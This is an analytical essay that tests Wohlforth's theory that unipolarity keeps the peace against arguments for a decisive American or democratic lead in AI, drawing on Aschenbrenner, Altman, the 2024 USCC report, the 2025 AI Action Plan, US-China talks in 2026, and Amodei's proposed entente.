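# Would a Decisive American or Allied Lead in AI Keep the Peace?

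## Unipolarity and Wohlforth's argument that it keeps the peace

Several writers on AI strategy, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have argued since 2024 that the United States or a coalition of democracies should gain a commanding lead in advanced AI, and that this lead would make the world more stable. Political scientists debated a similar idea a quarter of a century earlier. In 1999 William Wohlforth, then at Georgetown University, argued that a world with one superpower is peaceful because no other state can hope to displace it. If he was right about American power in general, similar reasoning might apply to power that comes from AI.

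A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in capability that would follow if AI systems did the research that improves AI. The hope behind the proposals is that whoever is somewhat ahead when the explosion begins might soon hold a decisive lead, an advantage in AI large enough to overpower any rival or dictate terms to it.

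### Counting poles

Polarity is the number of states in the top rank of power. A system with one such state is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with several multipolar. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, identify these states with a test that goes back to Kenneth Waltz, who did most to popularize the concept. To count as a pole, a state must hold an especially large share of the resources that states can use to achieve their ends, and it must excel in every component of power, which for Waltz meant population and territory, natural resources, the economy, military strength and the competence of its institutions. A rich country with a small army fails the test, and so does a heavily armed poor one. Scholars largely agree that at least four states passed before 1945, two by about 1950, and only the United States by the 1990s.

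The number of poles does not determine how often the strongest state gets its way. Ikenberry and colleagues distinguish power as resources from power as influence, and use "unipolarity" only for the distribution of resources. Hegemony is a matter of influence. A hegemon leads, and other states accept or at least tolerate its leadership. The United States could therefore be the only pole and still fail to pacify Afghanistan.

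Weaker states balance against a stronger one when they build up their own arms or form an alliance to offset its power. In the related security dilemma, a state arms for its own safety, but its neighbours cannot be sure that the arms are only for defence, so they arm too, and all of them end up poorer and no safer.

Both ideas gave scholars in the 1990s reason to expect trouble from a lone superpower. Neorealists, the school that Waltz founded, thought unipolarity was the least stable arrangement, because so much power in one place threatens every other state and moves them to restore a balance. The columnist Charles Krauthammer had written of a "unipolar moment", and the phrase caught on. Monteiro recalls in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that balance-of-power scholars spent the decade predicting that the moment would end when Russia recovered or when China, India or a united Europe rose.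 Hardly anyone expected a unipolar world to last, so few asked whether it was peaceful.

### The size of the American lead

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) set out to overturn that consensus. By stability he meant two separate things, peacefulness and durability. He took the pairing from a 1964 article in which Waltz defended the bipolar world of the Cold War. Waltz later called it an error to conflate peace and stability, as Monteiro (2011/12) notes in *Unrest Assured*. The distinction matters because one state could dominate for a century while fighting throughout, and a very peaceful order could collapse after ten years.

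Before he could argue for either, Wohlforth had to show that the world was unipolar. *从霸权稳定论到单极稳定论* ("From hegemonic stability theory to unipolar stability theory"; Wang Yiwei and Tang Xiaosong 2000), a hostile paper published a year later in a Chinese journal of international politics, gives the fullest short account of how he did this. In its account, Wohlforth defines unipolarity as a structure in which one state's capabilities are too great for the others to counterbalance, which excludes a multipolar system with one unusually strong member. He then compares the United States with its contemporaries and with the leading states of earlier centuries, and finds no match in either group. For many decades, he wrote, no other state was likely to be able to take on the United States "in any of the underlying elements of power".

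The same yardsticks appear, with figures for 2006, in the later article that he wrote with Ikenberry and Mastanduno:

| State | Share of the great powers' combined GDP | Share of the great powers' combined defence spending |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 46.1% | 65.6% |
| Japan | 15.2% | 5.4% |
| Germany | 10.1% | 4.6% |
| China | 9.2% | 6.1% |
| Britain | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| France | 7.8% | 6.6% |
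| Russia | 3.4% | 4.3% |

American defence spending came to 46 per cent of the world's total that year, but only about 4 per cent of the country's GDP, compared with an average of nearly 10 per cent in the peak Cold War years of 1950 to 1970. The gap was even wider in military research, on which the United States spent more than six times as much in 2004 as Germany, Japan, France and Britain combined. The low burden may matter most to Wohlforth's argument, because a state that leads the world on 4 per cent of its income can keep leading for a long time, and can spend more if a rival appears.

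Wohlforth's critics mostly accept his account of the gap in power. Monteiro, who rejects the claim that unipolarity is peaceful, describes the gap in even starker terms and reports that the American battle fleet is larger than the world's other seventeen ocean-going fleets combined. Ikenberry and colleagues concede that the lead also had limits from the beginning. Other powers could contest American forces in or near their own homelands, especially where nuclear weapons came into play, but only the United States could send major forces anywhere in the world.

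### How a lead would keep the peace

Wohlforth draws on two bodies of theory that usually conflict. One is hegemonic theory, including power transition theory, which holds that major war is most likely when a dissatisfied rising state approaches the leader in strength. The other is balance-of-power theory, from which he takes the claim that systems with fewer poles have fewer dangerous contests.

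Wohlforth begins with hegemonic rivalry, the contest between a leading state and a challenger over who leads the international system. A government considering such a challenge has to weigh the prize and its chance of winning against what it could lose by trying. A very large lead makes winning very unlikely and the likely losses ruinous. In Wang and Tang's summary, no other power could adopt a policy that depended on beating the United States in a war or a drawn-out competition, and none would do anything likely to provoke its full hostility. Wohlforth's claim is therefore that no rival would start the contest, which is stronger than saying that the leader would win it. Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States during the Cold War are often described as hegemons too, but both faced rivals who thought the lead was worth fighting over.

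In Wohlforth's argument, the alliances and arms programmes of the other major powers matter less when none of them can capture the leadership, since no shift among them can decide who runs the system. He also argued that the United States had the "means and motive to maintain key security institutions", and that these eased local conflicts and spared the other major powers an expensive competition. If two neighbours distrust each other but each expects the United States to stop the other from attacking, both can arm less, and the security dilemma between them weakens. *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics*, a critical essay from the Cato Institute, quotes later work in which Wohlforth, Brooks and Ikenberry described this regional role as a mixture of reassurance, deterrence and active management.

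The lead also has to be easy to see. States often stumble into crises because they disagree about who is stronger, and each believes the other will back down. Wohlforth reasoned that the clearer the distribution of power, the less likely states are to test it through an arms race or a confrontation. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) use the years before the First World War as a contrast. Britain could claim first place because of its navy and colonies, but its economy and army were smaller than Germany's. Germany had a smaller army than Russia, and the American economy dwarfed all three. Several governments could therefore look at those figures and each judge its own position favorably.

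The rest of the argument depends on this last step. A challenger holds back because it judges its own chances to be poor, so a lead that rivals could not observe, or did not believe in, would not deter them, however large it was.

### Why nobody would catch up

Wohlforth also had to argue that the American lead would last, because a peace that depends on the lead would end with it. He based his case on the size of the lead and on geography. Two oceans separate the United States from the other major powers, which sit close together in or around Eurasia. A Chinese build-up would alarm Japan, India and Russia long before it seriously threatened the United States, and their countermeasures would offset much of what China had gained. By protecting themselves, these states would do much of the balancing that the United States would otherwise have to do.

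Wang and Tang list the ways in which unipolarity might end and give Wohlforth's answer to each. The most obvious is that the other states form a coalition. He replies that alliances are far worse than single states at producing and using power. (Members have to agree on who pays, who commands and who risks the first blow, and each would rather leave the expense and the risk to others.) Coalitions against an overly powerful state have always had trouble acting together, and the ones that did form faced France, Germany or the Soviet Union, land powers in the middle of the continent with worried neighbours on several sides. A coalition against an offshore state that is already dominant would be even harder.

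Regional powers might instead build poles of their own. To do that, Germany, Russia, China or Japan would first have to dominate the surrounding region, and Wohlforth thought none of them could do so without losing more than it gained. These states had more freedom to act in the 1990s than during the Cold War, because the end of the superpower contest had made security in one region depend less on security in another, which gave local powers more influence within their own regions. Wohlforth thought this mattered little, since it did not make any of them powerful enough to change what the United States did.

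That leaves uneven growth, the one thing Wohlforth accepted could end unipolarity. Whether it does depends on how fast the major states grow and innovate relative to one another. He believed that the United States could decline quite far before it mattered, because he thought a sole pole needs less than the 50 per cent or so of relevant capabilities that many analysts supposed.

Part of Wohlforth's argument is true by definition. If unipolarity means a lead too great for others to counterbalance, then nobody counterbalances under unipolarity. Wohlforth says as much when he remarks that a system in which the others could reach parity would no longer be unipolar. How large the lead must be, and whether a given state has it, are questions of fact. They matter because, on the ordinary logic of balancing, a state that is strong and growing stronger but still within reach provokes resistance. Wohlforth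 disagrees with Waltz essentially because he is betting that the United States was already well beyond reach.

Wohlforth thought the main danger to unipolarity was that the United States would fail to stay involved in the world. He believed that other states wanted the order it provided, and that the better it provided that order, the longer its position would last. If the United States failed to turn its potential strength into the capabilities needed to maintain order, he thought, the great powers would soon be struggling over power and security again. He suspected that the weak point was the short-sightedness of American political institutions.

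### What Wohlforth did not claim

Wohlforth was writing about a lead that already existed, since the Soviet collapse had left the United States as the only superpower. He explains why other states would then leave things as they were. He does not address how they would behave while a state was still gaining such a lead, or whether they would let it succeed. In 1992 the Pentagon had drafted a strategy for preventing the rise of any global rival, and officials had backed away from it after an outcry. Wohlforth recommended that the United States keep up its existing role and did not propose a bid for more power.

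In Wang and Tang's account, Wohlforth says that unipolarity, a distribution of capabilities among the great powers, cannot solve all the world's problems. He argues that it reduces two of them, the competition for security and the competition for prestige among the strongest states. This argument does not cover civil wars, wars between minor powers, or wars between the leader and weaker countries. Monteiro based his objection on the last two, and Wohlforth (2012) answered him in *Review of Unrest Assured*.

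Wang and Tang thought the theory more dangerous than Wohlforth allowed. They argued that if unipolarity is stable, any means of preserving it, including war, will count as serving stability and therefore as legitimate. This goes too far. On Wohlforth's account, a large enough lead makes war between great powers pointless, so a leader that had to fight one to hold down a challenger would have shown that its lead was no longer large enough. But their concern has some basis, because Wohlforth told American policymakers that doing too little was a greater danger than doing too much, and a government could use that advice to justify many interventions. Americans still disagree about it. A paper from Defense Priorities (2024), a think tank that favours a smaller military role abroad, divides the field into "primacists", who support spending to keep the United States in an unchallengeable position,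 and "restrainers", who believe that it is already safe and has taken on too much.

### Is the world still unipolar?

By 2023 most observers thought the unipolar era was over. China had grown into an economic giant and Russia had invaded Ukraine. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks, his Dartmouth colleague and longtime co-author, replied that the American lead had shrunk but not disappeared. They called the result "partial unipolarity", as opposed to the "total unipolarity" of the 1990s.

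Much of their case depends on how power is measured. They admit that a fair-minded analyst looking only at GDP and military budgets could see two poles, but they distrust both measures. They consider Chinese economic statistics doubtful and cite the economist Luis Martinez, who used satellite readings of night-time light to estimate that Chinese growth in recent decades had been about a third lower than the official figures. They also think these totals don't reflect how much modern power depends on technology. American firms take 53 per cent of the profits in the world's high-tech industries, and Chinese firms take 6 per cent. In 2021 China earned almost $12 billion from other countries' use of its intellectual property, up from less than $1 billion in 2014, while the United States earned about $125 billion a year. To compare military reach, they counted thirteen kinds of system, from nuclear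 submarines to heavy transport aircraft, that allow a state to control the air, the open sea and space. China was below 20 per cent of the American level in eight of them and above a third in only two.

Brooks and Wohlforth also argue that today's weapons are so complex that China would need decades to close the gap with the United States. Earlier challengers could catch up faster. Before 1914, Germany could copy what the Royal Navy had and quickly build a competitive fleet. The Soviet Union could do much the same with missiles and nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War, when it spent more than a tenth of its GDP on defence. China, by contrast, has long kept its military spending at about 2 per cent of GDP. Brooks and Wohlforth also have not found the kind of balancing that a multipolar or bipolar world should produce. China and Russia have no formal alliance, and because both are regional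 military powers, combining their forces would not make them a global one.

Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, a *Foreign Affairs* exchange, objected to the standard. Great powers have never had to be equals. Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union were all much weaker than the strongest state of their day, but historians count them as poles because each could affect the others' calculations in peacetime and make a good showing in a war. A great power doesn't have to lead in technology either, as long as it has enough equipment that is "good enough". China, which had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s, now produces chips on a large scale. Shifrinson also thinks it matters whether states balance, regardless of how intensely. The United States has a defence budget near $1 trillion, but its officials still worry that they cannot meet their commitments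 in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time. They are also recruiting India and Japan against China, which a sole great power would not need to do.

Brooks and Wohlforth answered that this standard is so low that almost any state would qualify. Ukraine has influenced the great powers and fought well in a war, yet nobody calls it a pole. By the same test the Cold War was never bipolar and the 1990s were never unipolar, since China and Russia could have put up a decent fight then too. A definition that makes every system multipolar cannot help explain why one period differs from another. They gave a similar answer to Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former director of policy planning at the State Department, who wanted to count the European Union as a pole, with a GDP of $17.8 trillion against China's $19.4 trillion. As they had written in *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002), Europe could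 become a pole only with strong military capabilities and a body able to use them as a state would, and its governments have been unwilling to give up that much sovereignty.

Brooks and Wohlforth make the stronger case that the system is still unipolar, but Shifrinson weakens Wohlforth's argument about peace more than they admit. That argument depends on challengers seeing no point in trying. If China could make a good showing in a war over Taiwan, it has some reason to try, even in a unipolar system. Brooks and Wohlforth come close to conceding this. They agree with Shifrinson that the United States is more constrained than it was in the 1990s, and they attribute the boldness of Beijing and Moscow to the end of total unipolarity. Because the American lead is smaller, both governments will now run some risk of drawing American hostility. Brooks and Wohlforth even allow that the limited aims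 of China and Russia could set off a war between great powers, one that might go nuclear. They take comfort in the stakes being lower than they used to be. In the worst case they can foresee, Russia keeps about a fifth of Ukraine and China takes Taiwan, and neither gain would change the ranking of the powers. This is much less than Wohlforth offered in 1999, when the lead was large enough to prevent such tests altogether. It also suggests that the pacifying effect comes in degrees and fades as the gap narrows.

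In the same exchange, Robert Keohane, a political scientist at Princeton, accepted Brooks and Wohlforth's account of American strength but doubted that one could learn much about war from it. He thought the United States and China were most likely to blunder into war through an escalating quarrel, and that an expert in July 1914 would have learned more from studying how crises unfold than from comparing armies. Brooks and Wohlforth agreed that polarity alone does not prevent major war. But they argued that if the United States were not on top, more states would have nuclear weapons, governments would cooperate less, and the danger would be greater. They also pointed to nearly eighty years without a war between great powers. Wohlforth's Dartmouth page lists his later work on the subject, including a February 2024 lecture called "American Power and the Short Peace", a working paper of the same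 name with Carla Norrlöf, and a history of subversion between great powers, written with Jill Kastner and due out in January 2025.

The eighty years without great-power war are weaker evidence for unipolarity than they look, because the world had two superpowers for more than half of that time. Brooks and Wohlforth credit the peace to American engagement abroad, which continued through both the bipolar and unipolar periods. This may well be correct, but it would mean that engagement kept the peace, rather than unipolarity. Nuclear weapons were also present throughout. Only the years since 1991 test Wohlforth's own theory, and they are a single case, in which the leader's advantage was greatest at the start and has been shrinking for the last two decades.

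## The American lead in Aschenbrenner's essay and in official policy

Wohlforth wrote about a lead that the United States already held, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner writes about one that it would first have to win, against a rival he expects to compete hard for it. Aschenbrenner was an early member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than the people who supervise them. He says OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024 after he shared a security memo with its board, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts by the blogger Dubach. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay about where AI was heading. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" he argues that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence first, and by a comfortable margin.

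### Decades of weapons research in a few years

Aschenbrenner argues that once AI systems are better scientists than people, whoever owns enough computers can run billions of these systems day and night. Some would design weapons, and he expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that speed, twentieth-century militaries would have gone from cavalry to tank armies in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth aircraft and precision bombs soon after.

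He therefore puts superintelligence in a different class from stealth or hypersonic missiles. A country can make up for lagging in one of those with strengths elsewhere, but if it lags in the technology used to invent all the others, it will soon lag in everything. The leader would have far more weapons as well as better ones. Aschenbrenner thinks that robots will take over factory work and that growth could reach tens of per cent a year. An economy that grows at 30 per cent a year becomes almost fourteen times larger in a decade, while one that grows at 3 per cent becomes about a third larger.

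Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a gap would mean in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which at least matched the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. It also had plenty of time to dig in, and an attacker normally needs three to five times as many soldiers as a dug-in defender. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological advantage at 20 to 30 years. That advantage came from guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust, none of which was exotic.

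He then claims that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. He assumes that weapons would advance by a century in under ten years, so each year would bring more than ten years of progress at the ordinary rate, and a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991. If AI only tripled the pace of military research, a two-year lead would equal six ordinary years, far short of the coalition's. Aschenbrenner grants that unknown frictions could slow progress, but he thinks the leader would win easily even without godlike inventions. He believes a few months might be enough in a very fast intelligence explosion. He also expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

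The Gulf War is reasonable evidence about who wins when one side is decades ahead, but it is weaker evidence that a lead prevents war, since Iraq fought even after watching the strongest military power in the world assemble against it for months. Wohlforth's theory is consistent with this, because Iraq was never a contender for world leadership. But his theory also requires that rivals can see how far behind they are, and Iraq did not look far behind in the figures that governments usually count. Its weakness lay in sensors, software and training, and how much these mattered became clear during the war. A lead in AI would consist largely of similar advantages that those figures don't measure.

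### How China could catch up

Aschenbrenner warned against complacency about China. In mid-2024 he considered its best models comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, but he thought China could close the gap if it decided to, by building more and by stealing technology it could not develop itself.

Aschenbrenner noted that China could already make chips with the 7-nanometre process used to make Nvidia's A100, which American firms had recently used for their largest models. He estimated that Huawei's version cost two to three times as much for the same performance. A rich government could afford this, because making the chips is only a small part of a data centre's cost. He thought electricity would matter more. He expected the largest training cluster to need 100 gigawatts, and China had added about as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the United States has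 in total.

American laboratories had better algorithms, and Aschenbrenner thought that within a few years this advantage might be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he considered the laboratories' security so poor that Chinese spies could easily steal the algorithms. They could also copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished system. A state that stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion, and might finish first if it took fewer precautions. He therefore wanted Washington to lock down the laboratories at once. The lead he described depends on keeping secrets, unlike Wohlforth's, which depended in part on two oceans that no rival could copy.

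### Time for safety

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead would matter even if nobody ever fought with the new weapons. Developers do not yet know how to make sure that an AI system much smarter than people will do what they intend, a problem researchers call alignment. He thinks they can solve it, but may need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move a large share of their computing power from making models more capable to making them safe.

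A six-month pause would erase a government's two-month lead but only reduce a two-year lead to eighteen months. Aschenbrenner calls taking such a pause cashing in part of the lead. He regards a close race as the most dangerous case, because each side would rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of the other while both produced new weapons that kept upsetting deterrence. If security were poor, North Korea and other states might be close behind with stolen systems. Even if the United States came out narrowly ahead, he writes, it would "likely be a pyrrhic victory".

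This part of the argument applies to whichever country is ahead, since a two-year Chinese lead would give Beijing the same room to be careful. Aschenbrenner prefers an American lead because he fears what a dictatorship would do with superintelligence. Every past dictator has depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a coup. Robots programmed to obey one man would remove that check, and AI systems could watch each citizen for signs of dissent. A regime with these tools might never fall. He says that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and that he would rather trust a system that can correct its errors than assume that his own values are the right ones.

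### Why not a treaty?

Aschenbrenner calls it fanciful to hope that the two governments will instead agree to slow down together. He argues that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also understand that a state a few months behind might never catch up. Each side would be tempted to cheat and would suspect the other of already cheating.

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner compares a limit on superintelligence with the arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each. If one of them had secretly built more, the other could still have destroyed it, so cheating would have gained little. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be much more fragile, because the first state to build a few could dominate the rest. Aschenbrenner thinks a limit on superintelligence would be fragile in the same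 way. He adds that arms limits agreed during rapid technical change, such as the naval treaties after the First World War, have sometimes made matters worse.

Aschenbrenner is right that neither side could tolerate even brief cheating if a few months would decide everything. Otherwise, inspectors might catch a cheat in time. He also says little about what inspectors could see, though nobody could hide a cluster drawing 100 gigawatts, his own estimate for the largest. He could answer that the clusters would already exist for commercial use, and that a government could turn them over to AI research without building anything new. Inspectors would then have to find out what the computers were doing, which is much harder than locating them.

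### The bargain after victory

Aschenbrenner does want an agreement in the end, but on terms that the winner sets. Once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, it would make China and its other adversaries an offer. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return they would accept limits on its spread and rules for its safe use. He expects them to agree because they would know that they could not win. The United States would have its own reason to make the offer, since a cornered rival might otherwise try to sabotage the American programme by force. (He concedes in another footnote that everyone will have strong incentives to strike first before the leader has pulled away.)

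His model is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb, and American military power backed the arrangement. He calls it the only path shown to work. But the nonproliferation treaty let the Soviet Union and China keep the nuclear weapons they already had. Most of the states that gave up the option were weaker, and many had a superpower's protection. Aschenbrenner would ask the strongest rival to accept the position of a state without the bomb. Dubach raises the more practical difficulty that AI models are harder to contain. Governments could restrict nuclear weapons because making one takes uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which are scarce and easy to guard, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without limit.

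The promise of noninterference is also hard to believe. The United States could enforce China's side of the bargain, but China would by then be too weak to enforce the American side. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a state that will soon be stronger cannot bind itself to honour it. Aschenbrenner's implicit answer is that Beijing would have no better option. That might persuade a defeated government to negotiate, but the prospect of being left with no better option also gives that government a reason to act before it is defeated.

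### The premise about peace

Aschenbrenner states the unipolar premise plainly but does not argue for it: "We owe our peace and freedom to American economic and military preeminence." The sentence follows a list of the Chinese Communist Party's abuses and leads to his warning that America and its allies risk everything if they lose the race.

A little further on he writes that the world's survival of the Cold War "involved too much luck". The two statements are consistent if luck preserved the peace while the Soviet Union was a near equal, and American superiority has preserved it since. On this reading his view is very close to Wohlforth's, and he relies on the same short period after 1991. His earlier statement also joins two claims that could be true separately, since a country's strength may keep it free without keeping the rest of the world at peace.

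Aschenbrenner's predictions are more modest than his historical claims. He expects "a semblance of stability" after superintelligence and calls a healthy democratic lead "probably the safest path" through the danger. But most of the chapter is about how bad it would be to lose the race or win it narrowly. The officials and executives who took up the theme kept those warnings and largely dropped his claim that a lead would stabilize the world.

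### Altman's two futures

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made his version of the case in a July 2024 *Washington Post* piece, which Ma (2024) quotes at length in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*. He argued that either the United States and its allies would develop AI and spread its benefits widely, or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He said the United States was ahead, but that its rivals would spend enormous sums to overtake it.

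Altman called for an American-led coalition and proposed four steps: better security at the laboratories, far more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. He pointed to the organisation that manages internet domain names as a model for these bodies. OpenAI stood to gain from much of this, especially the data centres.

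In the passages Ma quotes, Altman expects a democratic lead to bring a more democratic world and a better chance of managing the technology's risks, but he does not claim that it would prevent war. He warns that authoritarian leaders could build new cyberweapons, threaten other countries and force companies to hand over user data. He cites Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world" as a reason to fear losing. He does not say how large the lead would be, although Aschenbrenner thinks a two-month lead and a two-year lead would produce very different worlds.

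### The Commission's Manhattan Project

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. All twelve members, from both parties, approved the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for and acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the members defined as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The government would sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give the project a priority rating so that suppliers served it first.

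The commissioners came closer than Altman to making a claim about stability. They wrote that Chinese technological progress threatens American economic and military leadership, and that it "may erode deterrence and stability in the Pacific" and tip the global balance of power. This implies that American superiority supports deterrence now. They also accused China of seeking "multipolarization", a world in which the United States and its allies are weaker and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are free to threaten their neighbours. The reasoning resembles Wohlforth's, in that the leader restrains other states and they grow bolder as it declines.

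But this is an argument for preserving today's balance in the Pacific, and the recommendation goes further. Being the first to build AI that outperforms people at everything would overturn that balance in America's favour, and the commissioners did not discuss how China would respond to a programme designed to do that. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and an adviser to the head of the software company Palantir, gave a reason for the proposal that would apply equally to either country. He told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power" (Martina and Tong, 2024).

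Helberg also said that China was racing towards AGI. The freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter replied that the Commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". The executive summary partly supports this criticism. Its AI findings describe Chinese work on autonomous vehicles for the military, data processing and decision-making, and "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to build advanced models, but none identifies a Chinese programme to reach AGI. The commissioners could reply that a cautious government prepares before it has proof, and that a closed political system would not announce such a programme. These points may justify watching China closely, but they are weaker grounds for starting the race.

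By May 2026, when Dubach closed his review, the AI companies had not merged into a national effort and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars for one. He notes that a presidential order of November 2025, the Genesis Mission, put the national laboratories to work on AI for science and borrowed the language of the Manhattan Project.

### Dominance in the AI Action Plan

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". It opens with a quotation from President Trump, who calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In the introduction, senior officials Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio write that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan also calls on the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively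 so that the United States can maintain its "global military preeminence".

Wohlforth and Trump both use the word "unchallenged," but the officials use it to describe a goal and never argue that reaching it would make war less likely. They promise prosperity, scientific discovery and security for Americans. Their comparison with the space race doesn't imply that a lead would prevent war either, because the Soviet Union remained a superpower with all its missiles after the United States won that race by putting men on the Moon.

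The plan also aims for a different kind of lead from Aschenbrenner's. It seeks to make American chips, models and software the standard everywhere. It calls for selling complete packages to any country willing to join an American AI alliance, and for using tariffs and export rules against allies that supply what the United States withholds from its adversaries. It also encourages American companies to release open-weight models, which anyone in the world can download and modify, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the government to treat the best models as military secrets. Open-weight models help the United States win users, but they also give a rival free use of American work.

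In a passage on testing, the officials write that the dangers in American frontier models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will have "in the near future". This is a sensible reason to test the models early, and it also means the officials expected adversaries to reach today's American level before long. Such a temporary lead can still be valuable, but nobody could use it to dictate terms unless a very short period were decisive.

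### Chips, brakes and talks in late 2026

The Action Plan calls advanced computing power essential to both the economy and new military capabilities, and recommends denying it to adversaries. It proposes checking the location of exported chips and extending controls to the parts of chip-making machines. Other decisions by the administration have gone partly the other way. In May 2025, two months before the plan appeared, it scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide limits on chip exports. In November 2025 it approved the sale of 70,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to the companies G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and HUMAIN, in Saudi Arabia. A month later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Dubach, who lists these decisions, concludes that Washington had turned a national security exception into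 a source of income.

Aschenbrenner had warned against building AI clusters in dictatorships that offer easy money, and had hoped that export controls would tighten. The sales do not give up the lead. The H200 is older than the GB300, and the United States still restricts China's access to advanced technology and sells it the H200 only under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published in late November 2026. But a government that believed a few months could decide the fate of the world would hardly sell its main rival good AI chips for a share of the proceeds. The administration either does not believe this or thinks the chips make little difference.

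Trump has also refused to slow development at home or to accept international limits on it. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. He called AI "almost completely good" and added that "we have to watch it". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, argued the same month for an urgent pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence, but the administration has only voiced caution. In Aschenbrenner's argument, a lead is made safe when the leader gives up some of its advantage to reduce the danger, and the administration's policy leaves out that step.

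The Trump administration has been more willing to talk to China. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House's timetable calls for a meeting by November. The administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not imply a specific focus on superintelligence.

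Before leaving for Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the two sides to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also said that neither side should have any illusions about their differences. After the meeting, he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, agreed with the two presidents. He told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He added that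 concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war are still lacking.

Aschenbrenner expected China to negotiate seriously only after it had lost the AI race. China has begun to talk while it is still competing, though so far about accidents and human control. Agreements on those subjects would not require either country to build less.

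## The entente of democracies proposed by Dario Amodei

Aschenbrenner expects the United States to win first and offer terms afterwards, whereas Dario Amodei wants a group of democracies to win together and to start offering terms during the race. Amodei proposed this entente in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mainly about the good that AI might do in medicine, poor countries and working life. The proposal takes up a few paragraphs in a section on peace and government.

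Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean systems smarter than almost all people at almost all things. He thinks they will tend to improve health and reduce poverty, but he sees no strong reason to expect them to favour peace or democracy, since AI can help either side in a conflict. If anything, he worries that better propaganda and surveillance will help dictators. He also recalls earlier hopes that failed, such as the belief at the start of the twentieth century that war was over, and the belief of American officials twenty years ago that trade would make China more liberal. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms on which it enters the world.

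### How the strategy is meant to work

Amodei calls the entente his "current guess" at the best way to do this. The coalition would first seek a clear advantage in AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply of chips, building bigger systems quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment that makes them. The equipment matters because a country that cannot buy good chips will try to make its own.

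The coalition then uses its advantage to build "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. At the same time, it offers the benefits of powerful AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. As the coalition grows, the remaining adversaries have fewer partners and fall further behind in medicine and income. Amodei hopes that eventually even the worst of them will see that they are better off taking the same bargain as everyone else. They would give up competing with the democracies, receive all the benefits and avoid a war with a stronger enemy.

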